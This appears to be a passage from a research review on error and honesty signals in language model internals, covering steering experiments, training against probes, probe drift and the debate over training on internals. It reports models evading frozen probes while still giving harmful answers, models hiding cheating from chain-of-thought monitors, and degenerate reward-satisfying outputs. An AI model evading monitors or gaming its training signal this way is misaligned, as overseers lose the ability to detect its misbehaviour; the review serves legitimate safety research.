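At α = 1, the intervention removes the hidden state's component along the probe's direction. At α = 2, it reverses that component, and at α = 8 it reverses it and makes it seven times as large. The researchers also used the probe to choose among several solutions, asked the model to revise its work, and patched in hidden states from correct solutions.

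| Attempt | 3B, before | 3B, after | 7B, before | 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering at α = 8 | 53% | 47% | 60% | 64% |
| Choosing among 12 solutions by probe instead of at random | 56% | 62% | 72% | 70% |
| Revising every solution | 60% | 57% | 70% | 67% |
| Replacing hidden states with those from a correct solution | 65% | 35% | 33% | 33% |
| Blending the two equally | 65% | 0% | 33% | 7% |

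Weaker steering changed accuracy by at most three percentage points. The most common of the 12 answers was right on 75% of problems for both models, well above the accuracy of the answer selected using the probe. At least one of the 12 was right on about 90% of problems. Revision raised accuracy by just one percentage point, even when the researchers used the answer key to trigger it only for wrong solutions.

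The researchers conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", but only some of these experiments bear on that claim. Choosing among solutions measures how well the probe ranks solutions to the same problem, and asking for revisions measures how well the model can repair its work. Neither changes the signal. Patching changes it, but also replaces everything else in the hidden state, including the numbers the model is working with. A collapse in accuracy therefore doesn't show what the error signal does.

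In the same patching experiment, subtracting only the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. All the percentages for that model match fractions of 15, so it was probably tested on 15 problems and solved two more of them after the subtraction. That gain is too small to establish an improvement, but it isn't evidence of failure.

Accuracy is also a narrow test. Silencing an error signal in a model would not supply the missing calculation, just as removing a person's ERN would not turn a wrong button press into a right one. A signal could still make the model hesitate, recheck a step or decline to answer, but the researchers would have needed to strengthen the signal and count those behaviours to find out. Their results do support the claim that manipulating the signal in these ways did not reliably improve maths answers. The researchers did not test training on the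 signal, and they suggest that such training might teach a model to act on it.

### A direction that moves hallucination rates

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) greatly changed how often a model's summaries contained hallucinations by adding a single direction to its activations. They trained a linear probe to detect sentences that a source text did not support, then added the probe's direction to a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B once, as it began to summarise a news article. GPT-4.1 judged 128 summaries at each strength. It found hallucinations in 86% of them with the strongest push towards hallucination and in 35% with the strongest push the other way.

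However, repetition also changed, appearing in fewer than 5% of summaries at the first extreme and 84% at the second. When the researchers ran a similar probe on a million passages of unrelated text, the passages with the lowest hallucination scores were full of repeated phrases and formulaic language. The direction may therefore represent something like new material versus copied material. A summary that repeats itself has less room for invented details, so pushing towards copying would lower the hallucination rate without making the model better at checking facts. The researchers interpret the result as causal evidence for a hallucination signal. It shows that the direction affects the output, but the change in repetition leaves it unclear whether the direction represents hallucination.

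The same study found that light fine-tuning made hallucinations easier to detect. The researchers trained three models for two passes over 1,000 correct story endings, with no examples of hallucinations, and then fitted new probes. The probes' F1 scores on stories with logical contradictions rose by between 0.10 and 0.17, with Gemma-2-9B's going from 0.75 to 0.89. Learning what consistent endings look like may have made contradictions stand out more. But the dataset has 2,000 examples, so if half are correct, the 1,000 training texts could include correct endings from the probes' test set, and the models might simply have recognised them. Hu and colleagues found no consistent gain for probes when they fine-tuned models on correct answers.

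### Why the results differ

The two studies used the signal for different purposes. A model can avoid an unsupported claim by leaving it out, but to correct a maths solution it must find the right step. Other steering experiments show the same difference between withholding an answer and improving it.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with the option to abstain. They built a direction from the difference between confident and unconfident correct answers and added it to the hidden states on 500 other questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed confidence down and on 7.0% when they pushed it up, while accuracy on the questions it answered only changed from 59.2% to 53.7%. The signal therefore strongly affected whether the model answered but had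 little effect on how often its answers were right. However, the researchers defined confidence as the gap between the best answer and the option to abstain, so the direction already partly represented abstention.

The effect also depends on the type of error. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered three models towards a direction for "unknown" on questions about obscure facts. They separated wrong answers that a model rarely repeated from those it gave in at least four of five further attempts. Steering turned an additional 18% to 44% of the rarely repeated errors into abstentions, but only 2% to 5% of the frequently repeated ones. It seldom corrected an error, even when the model had answered correctly in another attempt, and steering towards a random direction corrected about as many. An overseer who used such a signal to make a model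 more cautious would therefore mostly prevent errors that repeated sampling could already expose.

A direction that is good for reading a signal may also be poor for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions of the form

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹·Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements, Σ describes how much hidden states vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the direction gives less weight to numbers in the hidden state that vary a lot within a group. With a very large λ, the direction approaches that of Δμ. Suppose one number differs by 2 between the groups and has a variance of 4, while another differs by 1 and has a variance of 0.25. If the two vary independently and λ is close to zero, their weights are 0.5 and 4, so the probe gives the second number eight times the weight of the first, even though the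 first differs more between the groups.

In all three models, the best probes for truthfulness had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. But steering with them shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with Δμ did, when both disturbed unrelated text equally. Yuan and colleagues also steered with a probe's weights, so they may have chosen a weak direction. This can't fully explain the contrast with the summaries, because O'Neill and colleagues used probe weights too.

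Strong steering has the opposite problem, since a model can respond to an extreme value of a feature that has little influence on its ordinary decisions. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined a feature of Gemma 2 2B that is more active for names the model doesn't recognise. Steering with this feature at a published strength raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%. They then changed the feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it to a high but naturally occurring value raised the share declined by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Setting it to the value that strong steering produces, which is beyond anything they observed in ordinary text, raised the share by 12 points.

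Che and Li propose swapping the signal's natural values between matched questions instead. Installing the value from an unfamiliar name into a question about a familiar one tests whether the signal is enough to make the model abstain. Removing it from the unfamiliar question tests whether abstention depends on it. For a direction separating familiar from unfamiliar names in Llama 3.1 8B, installing the value reproduced 89% of the natural difference in abstention, but removing it eliminated only 7%. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. The Llama result could mean that other parts of the model carry the same information and compensate when one copy is removed. A signal can therefore drive behaviour even when removing it in one place has almost no effect.

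Experiments on individual neurons have also produced conflicting results. *H-Neurons* (2025) identified a small set of neurons, fewer than 0.1% of the total, whose activity predicts hallucinations, and linked them to the model's tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, setting such neurons to zero changed the hallucination rate by only 0.2 percentage points. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that suppressing such neurons shifted accuracy more than suppressing random ones did, but that the selected neurons belong to larger groups with correlated activity. If many neurons carry the signal, silencing a few is a weak test of whether the signal affects the answer.

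### Models that respond to inserted doubt

A model may be able to act on a warning even if it doesn't produce one itself. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested the two abilities separately in four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. The models solved maths problems and, after each step, rated their confidence, as a percentage, in that step and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first mistake in 2,017 solutions. In a blind check of 30 solutions, it agreed with Theron on 28.

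The models' stated confidence hardly changed when they made mistakes. At the first wrong step, average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. It fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of mistakes in Llama and at no more than 1.6% in the other models. Among steps at the same position in a solution, confidence distinguished right steps from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.561, where 0.5 is chance.

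Theron then cut solutions off after the first mistake, changed both percentages and let the model continue. When the text gave 10% confidence instead of 95%, the share of continuations that reached the right answer rose by between 3.7 and 22.5 percentage points. Instructing the models to re-examine earlier steps whenever confidence was below 50% helped all four further, but none recovered in more than 39% of cases.

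The models also reacted to doubt when nothing was wrong. With the same instruction, a confidence of 10% led Llama to use words of reconsideration, such as "wait" or "mistake", in 92.3% of continuations after a wrong step and 91.7% after a right one. It often abandoned sound work as a result. Inserting doubt is therefore worthwhile only if enough of the warnings are correct:

minimum share of correct warnings = loss / (gain + loss)

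The gain is the improvement when the step was wrong, and the loss is the damage when it was right. These are the figures with the instruction to re-examine:

| Model | Gain after a wrong step | Loss after a right step | Correct warnings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0 points | 5.8 points | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 points | 22.8 points | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.5 points | 11.0 points | 81.4% |
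| Phi-4 | 35.0 points | 9.1 points | 20.5% |

The figures for Phi-4 are uncertain because they come from at most 25 problems. When errors are rare, even a fairly good detector may be right in only about 30% of the warnings it gives. That rate would be barely enough for Qwen and far too low for Llama or Mistral.

Theron changed the visible text and did not read the hidden states. The experiment therefore shows that models can act on a warning, but not whether they already had an internal signal that their stated percentages didn't reflect. Cacioli's experiments suggest that models can have such a signal. A developer could try using a probe's output to set the inserted percentages, but the model would then act on the probe's false alarms as readily as on its correct warnings.

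### What an overseer can do with each kind of signal

An error signal that doesn't affect the model's answer is still useful to an overseer, who can reject a flagged answer, send it to a person or ask a stronger model. But the overseer shouldn't expect the model to use the signal to correct itself.

The difference also matters for later training. Suppose training rewards a model only for its output. To a first approximation, the incentive to change an internal signal is a product:

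effect of signal on reward = effect of signal on output × effect of output on reward

For a pure gauge, the first factor is zero, so the reward does not directly raise or lower the signal. The reward does not preserve the signal either, so training may weaken it by accident, as happened in one of the models that Carmichael followed.

Training can also make an internal signal affect behaviour that it did not affect before. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B that made a reasoning model derived from it backtrack, or stop and try another approach. The same direction did not make the base model backtrack. Reasoning training seems to have connected an existing representation to a new behaviour. The direction did not closely match when the model backtracked, so it is at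 most one part of the mechanism, and the study covers only one pair of models. A similar connection could explain RAGognizer's fall in hallucinations, but so could its training text.

Once an error signal affects behaviour, training can reward the model for weakening it. Kumaran and colleagues report abstention rates and accuracies which imply that the model answered about 20% of all questions correctly and 14% wrongly when its confidence was pushed down, and 50% correctly and 43% wrongly when it was pushed up. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, pushing confidence up raises the average score from 0.20 to 0.50, so training would favour suppressing doubt. If each wrong answer instead loses one point, the scores are nearly equal, at 0.06 and 0.07. If it loses two, they are −0.08 and −0.36, and training would favour keeping the doubt.

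## What happens to the signal when training acts on it

A developer who can read an error signal may want to train on it, for example by rewarding the model whenever a probe detects no error. The model may then make fewer errors, or it may keep making them in ways the probe no longer detects, which is called obfuscation. Further training can also stop a probe from working even if nobody trains on its score. Most experiments on these risks concern harmful requests, deception or toxic language, and few concern factual errors.

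### Two ways to lower a probe's score

Joint detection training rewards high scores on errors and low scores on everything else, so it encourages hidden states that separate the two. A probe penalty penalises high scores even on errors. The model can lower its score by making fewer errors, or by changing its hidden states so that the probe no longer detects the errors it makes.

Suppose that each hidden state has only two numbers, and that a probe computes z by subtracting 2 from the first number. A positive z means an error. A wrong answer has the hidden state (3, 1) and scores 1, and a right answer has the hidden state (1, 1) and scores −1. One form of probe penalty is

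penalty = max(0, 1 + z)

This gives 2 for the wrong answer and 0 for the right one. If the model learns to give the right answer instead, the penalty falls to 0, as the developer intended. But it also falls to 0 if the model keeps giving the wrong answer and its hidden states change in one of the ways shown in the last three rows:

| Change | Wrong answer | Right answer | Scores from the original probe | Can a refit probe separate them? |
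|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 and −1 | Yes |
| Joint detection training | (4, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 and −2 | Yes |
| All hidden states shift | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1 and −3 | Yes |
| The difference moves to the second number | (1, 3) | (1, 1) | −1 and −1 | Yes |
| The difference disappears | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | −1 and −1 | No |

A frozen probe stays fixed while the model trains, and a refit probe is retrained on the changed model. After a uniform shift, the frozen probe still scores the wrong answer higher, so its AUROC is unchanged and lowering its threshold fixes it. If the difference moves to the second number, the frozen probe is no better than guessing, but a refit probe works. If the difference disappears, no probe on these hidden states can find the error. Joint detection training does not push the model toward any of these changes, because they all lower the score of a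 wrong answer.

A KL penalty does not prevent them either. If developers apply it to the same prompts as the probe penalty, it could even encourage obfuscation, because better answers change the output and so increase the KL penalty, whereas hidden states can change without affecting the output.

### Frozen and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares keeping the probe fixed with updating it as the model changes. The main comparison concerns harmful answers rather than errors. The researchers started with two models that readily comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose tendency to refuse they had removed. They fitted probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from an existing dataset.

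At each of up to 50 training steps, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts. The probes scored the hidden states of these answers, and the researchers updated a LoRA adapter to reduce

total loss = probe penalty + β · divergence from the original model

They measured the divergence on ordinary, harmless exchanges, so this term did not directly discourage safer answers to harmful prompts.

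The researchers froze the probes in some runs. In others, they ran the stored answers through the updated model after every step and either kept fitting the existing probes or fitted new ones from scratch. They tried a single linear probe and a set of 16 nonlinear probes, which flags a token if any of the 16 does.

With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero while the models went on giving harmful answers. Their average score on 100 test prompts stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how much usable harmful content an answer contains. These are the average scores on 40 other harmful prompts:

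| Model and detector | Before training | Frozen | Continuously updated | Refit from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The frozen probes failed because training moved the hidden states of both harmful and harmless answers in the same direction across the probe's fixed boundary, as in the third row of the two-number example. The two groups were still separable. Linear probes refitted after the models were trained against a frozen linear probe had an AUROC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

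When the probe is updated as the model trains, a shift of this kind does not lower the penalty for long, which probably explains why the models' behaviour changed instead. The updated linear probes rotated by as much as 90 degrees during training, so an overseer who kept the original probe could have ended up reading a direction almost unrelated to the one that now separated harmful from harmless text.

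At the training steps the researchers selected, explicit refusals still made up at most 1% of the less harmful models' responses to harmful prompts. When asked how to make a bomb, the trained Llama described a "bomb dish" and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other responses appeared to comply but contained only placeholders, and many were broken text, especially from Mistral. One request for fake customer reviews produced a list of ascending numbers. The researchers explain that a probe objective does not specify what a good response looks like. Similarly, a model penalized for an error signal could learn to write vague answers with few claims to check.

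The improvement was also easy to undo. The Llama model trained with 16 updated probes had a harmfulness score of 0.09, which rose to 0.83 after the researchers fine-tuned it on 400 harmless conversations. The same fine-tuning raised the score of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had ordinary safety training, only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the fine-tuning overrode the small adapter update.

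### Honesty and the limits of a readable signal

The same study used updated probes, trained on examples of models instructed to deceive, to make Qwen3-14B more honest. It measured honesty with 100 prompts from MASK, a test that asks a model what it believes and then pressures it to say something else. An answer is dishonest if it contradicts the stated belief.

Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, to 0.70 with sets of nonlinear probes, and to 0.75 with sets of linear probes. General ability stayed close to the original model's, and the answers remained coherent. When a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model made up whistleblowers and secret memos, while a trained version replied that the fossil evidence for the dinosaur was overwhelming.

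These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the training step that scored highest for honesty on the same 100 prompts. The test also measures whether a model says what it believes, not whether the belief is true. A model that sincerely gives a wrong date counts as honest, so the result provides little evidence about factual errors.

Fresh linear probes fitted after training detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. These figures come from stored examples of instructed deception, the same kind of text used to fit the probes. On MASK, which tests for lies told under pressure, fresh probes reached 0.69 to 0.72 after training, compared with 0.73 before. Training therefore did little damage to the signal, but the probes were already poor at detecting lies told under pressure.

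Tests on stored text also show only that a model's hidden states still distinguish between honest and deceptive text it reads. An overseer needs to know whether those states reveal the model's own deception. The recipe for a "bomb dish" shows how the two can differ. A newly trained harmfulness probe scored the word "bomb" highest, which the researchers take as evidence that the harmful concept remains detectable. But the recipe was harmless, so the probe was partly responding to the topic of the request.

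The researchers leave open whether their results would hold under stronger optimisation. Other researchers have trained models to evade probes, so a readable signal after 30 or 50 training steps does not show that obfuscation is impossible.

### Training on preferences

A developer can also train on a probe's judgements without putting its score into the loss. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compared the two approaches on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training. The study covered only toxic language, and the model responded to toxic comments from an online discussion dataset.

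For the first approach, the model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments. A probe labelled the least toxic response as preferred and the most toxic one as rejected. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

loss = −log σ(β · (log r⁺ − log r⁻))

Here r⁺ is the preferred response's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the original model, and r⁻ is the same ratio for the rejected response. Both ratios start at 1, which gives a loss of 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the preferred response's probability and halving the rejected one's lowers the loss to 0.63.

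The probe's score does not appear in this formula. The probe selected the preferred responses before training began, using the original model's hidden states, so the model could not reduce the loss just by changing its hidden states.

The second approach was supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 toxic comments, with a frozen probe's estimate of toxicity added to the usual next-token loss:

total loss = next-token loss + λ · p

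Training could reduce this loss by changing the hidden states that the probe read. Wehner and Fritz then tested the training probes, held-out probes that had played no part in the training, and refit probes:

| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refit probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs chosen by a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
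| DPO, pairs chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one-probe penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten-probe penalty | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before DPO, 23% of responses were toxic. Training on the probes' preferences reduced this to 14% or 15% and left toxicity easy to detect. Training on the text classifier's preferences reduced it further but made toxicity much harder to detect. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training with probes encourages the model to keep the features that distinguish preferred from rejected responses.

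The test labels could also explain part of the difference. The researchers used the same text classifier to choose the baseline's training pairs and to label responses as toxic when they tested the probes. Training against this classifier may have removed the responses it rated most clearly toxic and left borderline ones, which would be harder for any probe to separate.

Supervised training with a probe penalty had no such advantage. The penalty reduced toxic responses from 38% to 35%, a difference of three responses on a 100-prompt test. The training probes became slightly less accurate, while refit probes were about as accurate as without the penalty. Wehner and Fritz believe that fine-tuning lowered the scores of both toxic and non-toxic responses, so that a lower threshold would restore much of the probes' accuracy. If so, this is a milder case of the shift that disabled the frozen harmfulness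 probes.

The researchers ran each experiment once and describe the results as noisy. They cannot tell whether preference training removed the toxic reasoning or only the toxic wording. If it removed the reasoning, an overseer would have little to find, but if it removed only the wording, the signal would fire on acceptable responses.

### Rewards based on the original model's hidden states

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes for factual errors to train Gemma-3-12B-IT. They rewarded the model for dealing well with claims that a probe had flagged, rather than penalising it for a high hallucination score.

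The model first writes a long factual answer. One probe finds the checkable claims in it, and another estimates the probability that each claim is hallucinated. If this estimate is at least 0.7, the model receives the claim in a separate context and keeps, corrects or withdraws it. Two more probes estimate whether a correction or withdrawal succeeded, and their estimates are the main part of the reinforcement learning reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, provided the labels for fitting all these probes and also graded the final results.

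During training, the probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text:

probe score = probe(original model's hidden states for the text)

The trained model could affect this score only by writing different text, not by shifting its own hidden states. Training put even less pressure on the hallucination probe, since the probe selected the claims to work on but did not contribute to the reward.

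With this design, the model can still write corrections that fool the reward probes. Gemini's grades suggest this was not the main effect, because the share of correctly flagged hallucinations that the model successfully corrected or withdrew rose from 17% to 52%. But Gemini also labelled the probes' training data, so its grades would not reveal mistakes the probes learned from its labels.

With 32 attempts at each correction and a probe choosing among them, the complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Averages over three runs show where the reduction came from:

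| Stage | Hallucinated claims per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original number |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model writing without corrections | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Corrections inserted while the model writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| Flagged claims successfully corrected or withdrawn | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first 10 points of the 58% reduction come from a change in what the model writes unaided. The trained model made almost as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so it did not achieve this by saying less. The next 35 points come from inserted corrections reducing hallucinations in the text that followed them. The last 13 points count the errors that the corrections resolved, minus the true claims they spoiled. The original model, without reinforcement learning, had 31% fewer hallucinations when combined with the probes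 and inserted corrections, so training accounts for less than half of the 58%.

Training also made the model far too willing to accept false alarms. The original model kept about 37% of the true claims that the probe had wrongly flagged, while the trained model kept almost none. The reward rules gave nothing for text that kept a claim, so the model had no incentive to defend a true one. The answers averaged about one false alarm each, compared with more than nine hallucinations caught, but the balance would be much worse on material where the model rarely makes errors. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken correction disrupted the rest of the text. In one of these, the model described a real legal case and then repeatedly wrote that it had never heard of the case.

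The hallucination signal survived this training, and the same threshold of 0.7 worked almost as well on the trained model's own hidden states. With no corrections inserted, 88% of the alarms were correct. The probes caught 61% of the trained model's hallucinations, compared with 62% of the original model's, and false alarms rose from about 1.2 to 1.3 per answer.

The reward probes, which training had acted on more directly, also ranked attempts about as well after training as before. When they chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction, about 55% of flagged hallucinations were corrected or withdrawn, whether the probes read the original model's hidden states or the trained model's. This comparison depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not reveal a shift that affected them all equally.

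Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in their experiment, learning the intended behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, though they say more optimisation could change this. Their results support using a frozen copy of the model to score the text, but do not show what would happen to an error signal if training penalised the model through its own hidden states.

### Drift after ordinary training

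Further training can make a frozen probe less accurate by changing the model's hidden states, even when the probe plays no part in the training. This is known as drift. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured it with linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes targeted harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and prompts that the model should refuse, but not errors.

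Duan froze the probes and tested them on 2,520 combinations of model, property, layer, update and probe. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, reduced the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning caused a drop of that size in 43% of cases, or 54% when Duan fine-tuned a quantized model. It left the AUROC below 0.70 in about 14% of cases.

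Most of the lost information was still in the hidden states. In a sample of 42 cases, refit probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same texts through the old and new models, finds a matrix A that maps the new hidden states onto the old ones, and gives the result to the frozen probe:

repaired score = probe(A · new hidden state)

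In a smaller test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The standard was lenient, though, because a repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70.

Probes for errors may be more vulnerable than these averages suggest, because they usually read the model's answer. In a check of 12 cases, probes that read the response lost 0.082 in AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. The loss also depends on what the probe detects. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that detect prompts the model should refuse, so an error probe may not be as stable as another kind of probe on the same model.

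Other studies also report mixed results. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reviews evidence that tools built on a base model often still work on its fine-tuned versions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports much faster decay in models still in training, where probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Mapping the new hidden states back to the old ones restored access to the information. But the paper also describes a failure in which even freshly fitted probes lost accuracy, which means the information itself was gone.

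Checks based on the AUROC can also miss drift. When Shire and Kim applied Duan's criteria to their 18 comparisons of harmful-prompt probes, the criteria flagged none. Yet at a fixed threshold, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in another. When the rate falls that far, the probe may also miss more harmful prompts.

Shire and Kim also describe a study of probes that predict the errors of a model that processes both images and text. Further training mostly shifted all the probe's scores by a similar amount, which preserved their order but made the probabilities inaccurate. This study is closer to an error signal for language models than the work on harmful prompts, and it suggests that an overseer should expect to recalibrate an error probe after each update.

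Recalibration is harder for errors than for harmful prompts. Stored harmless prompts are still harmless after an update, so they need no new labels. But the new model may answer a stored question differently, and someone then has to check the new answer. The overseer could run old, checked answers through the new model, but the threshold would then depend on text the new model did not write. Duan's mapping method needs no labels, but it can recover only information that the new model still has. An error signal that developers added with a small adapter could be especially vulnerable if later training can overwrite it as easily as it removed the probe-trained Llama's harmlessness.

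## The dispute over training on model internals

AI safety researchers disagree about whether developers should use a model's internal activity in training. Critics think doing so would ruin the last independent check on the model, while others think the danger depends on the method and that researchers should measure how large it is. Most of the dispute concerns deception and cheating, but much of it also applies to error signals.

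### The case for leaving internals alone

In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes a model's final output, the method that produced it, and the technique an overseer uses to analyse that method. His rule, quoted in Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), is to train only on the output. He argues that training on the technique teaches the model to defeat it, and overseers then can't tell when the model is misbehaving. Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly improves the thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect.

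A critic who replied to Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) describes a series of fallbacks. If training on behaviour only teaches a model to look good, an overseer can read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If that becomes unreliable, the overseer can examine the hidden states. But if developers have trained on the hidden states too, a lack of alarms may only mean that the model's bad behaviour has become harder to detect. This is the argument for a held-out detector, which developers never use in training and keep for auditing the finished model.

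Losing one of these checks can make misbehavior much harder to detect. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) that a monitor reading the chain of thought can be far better at catching cheating than one that sees only actions and outputs. They also showed that training against such a monitor can lead a model to misbehave without revealing it in its reasoning.

The same critic objects that AI companies assume a useful method is harmless until someone shows that it causes obfuscation. A method that appeared to stop cheating might therefore go into use before anyone had a reliable held-out detector to check it.

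### The case for research

Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replies that all training optimises a measurable proxy for what developers want. By convention, developers train on outputs, avoid training on the chain of thought, and mostly ignore the internals. He sees no reason in principle to treat internals differently from outputs, and thinks whether to train on them depends on facts that nobody has established. Training on internals might also help with goals that are hard to specify through behaviour, such as making sure a model doesn't behave well only because it knows someone is watching.

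Nanda also objects to treating interpretability as a single tool that either works or breaks. If linear probes fail, nonlinear probes might still work, as might activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about hidden states. In any case, he doubts that internals are a dependable audit yet, because there is no lie detector he trusts. He argues that researchers should find out what happens when they train on internals, but does not claim that companies should train their most advanced models this way.

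He also argues that a reward model, which scores outputs during reinforcement learning, is much like a probe on a network's last layer, and that using reward models doesn't seem to have done interpretability much harm. But a reward model is usually a separate network, so the model in training can't change the hidden states used to compute the score, which weakens the comparison.

There is better evidence that training only on outputs doesn't keep the other checks intact. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this training can make a model's reasoning look safe. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. And because the output depends on the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning can make a rewarded output more likely, so training reinforces that reasoning.

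Hidden states can change in a similar way. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) reviews *The Obfuscation Atlas*, in which Taufeeque and colleagues trained models on coding tasks that were easy to cheat on. The AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. The hidden states drifted even when the reward had no probe penalty, and adding one did not increase the drift. A new probe fitted to the same coding task still detected the cheating perfectly. The text classifier that Wehner and Fritz used in preference training may also have made toxicity harder to detect.

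These results undermine Mowshowitz's rule as a guarantee, but they don't show that training on internals is safe. Models quickly learned to evade the frozen probes, which is a clear example of what he feared.

### Goodfire's plans and the commercial worry

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by co-founder Thomas McGrath, sharpened the dispute in February 2026. Goodfire wants to use interpretability to control what a model learns from each training example. In McGrath's illustration, a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate slang becomes better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire would split each update into labelled parts and keep only the maths.

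McGrath accepts that crude versions of this approach fail. If developers delete the "pirate" direction from each update, the model finds another way to represent pirate speech. He therefore wants methods that don't work against what training is pushing the model to learn, a principle Goodfire calls "not fighting backprop". *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* says that choosing among parts of an update is different from penalising bad thoughts, but that it is unclear whether the difference is enough to prevent obfuscation.

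Goodfire's best evidence is its work on hallucinations, where probes on a frozen copy of the model supplied the reward. McGrath says the approach kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. That supports this design, but not the more ambitious plan of selecting parts of an update.

Some critics are more concerned about the business than the method. Goodfire announced the research programme alongside a $150 million funding round that valued it at $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. A critic replying to Nanda could not see where investors expected the profits to come from, unless Goodfire helped leading AI companies train their models. Nanda thought this unlikely. He argued that there are only about five such companies and that they could rediscover the methods themselves, so he doubted that any would pay more than about $25 million.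 He thought companies that fine-tune open models were more likely buyers.

In July 2026, Goodfire announced a private beta of Silico, a platform for training language models, and said it had used Silico to reproduce the hallucination work. The technique is therefore moving towards commercial use, though not necessarily in the most advanced models. McGrath wrote that solutions to the auditing problem would need extensive testing before anyone used them in those models.

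### Frozen probes or refitted ones

Nanda is more worried about probes that researchers keep refitting during training than about frozen ones. With regular refitting, a model can't keep evading the probe just by shifting its hidden states, so it must either behave better or make the information unreadable to any probe of that kind. Nanda expects refitting to make the training more effective but also more harmful to later audits.

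A reader objected that a model which has shifted its hidden states once will probably just shift them again, so continuing after a refit should be no riskier than starting. Nanda replied that the pressure against being readable builds up. Both could be right. If each refit carries an independent 0.1% chance of making the information unreadable, no refit is riskier than the one before, but the total risk is about 5% after 50 refits and 63% after 1,000.

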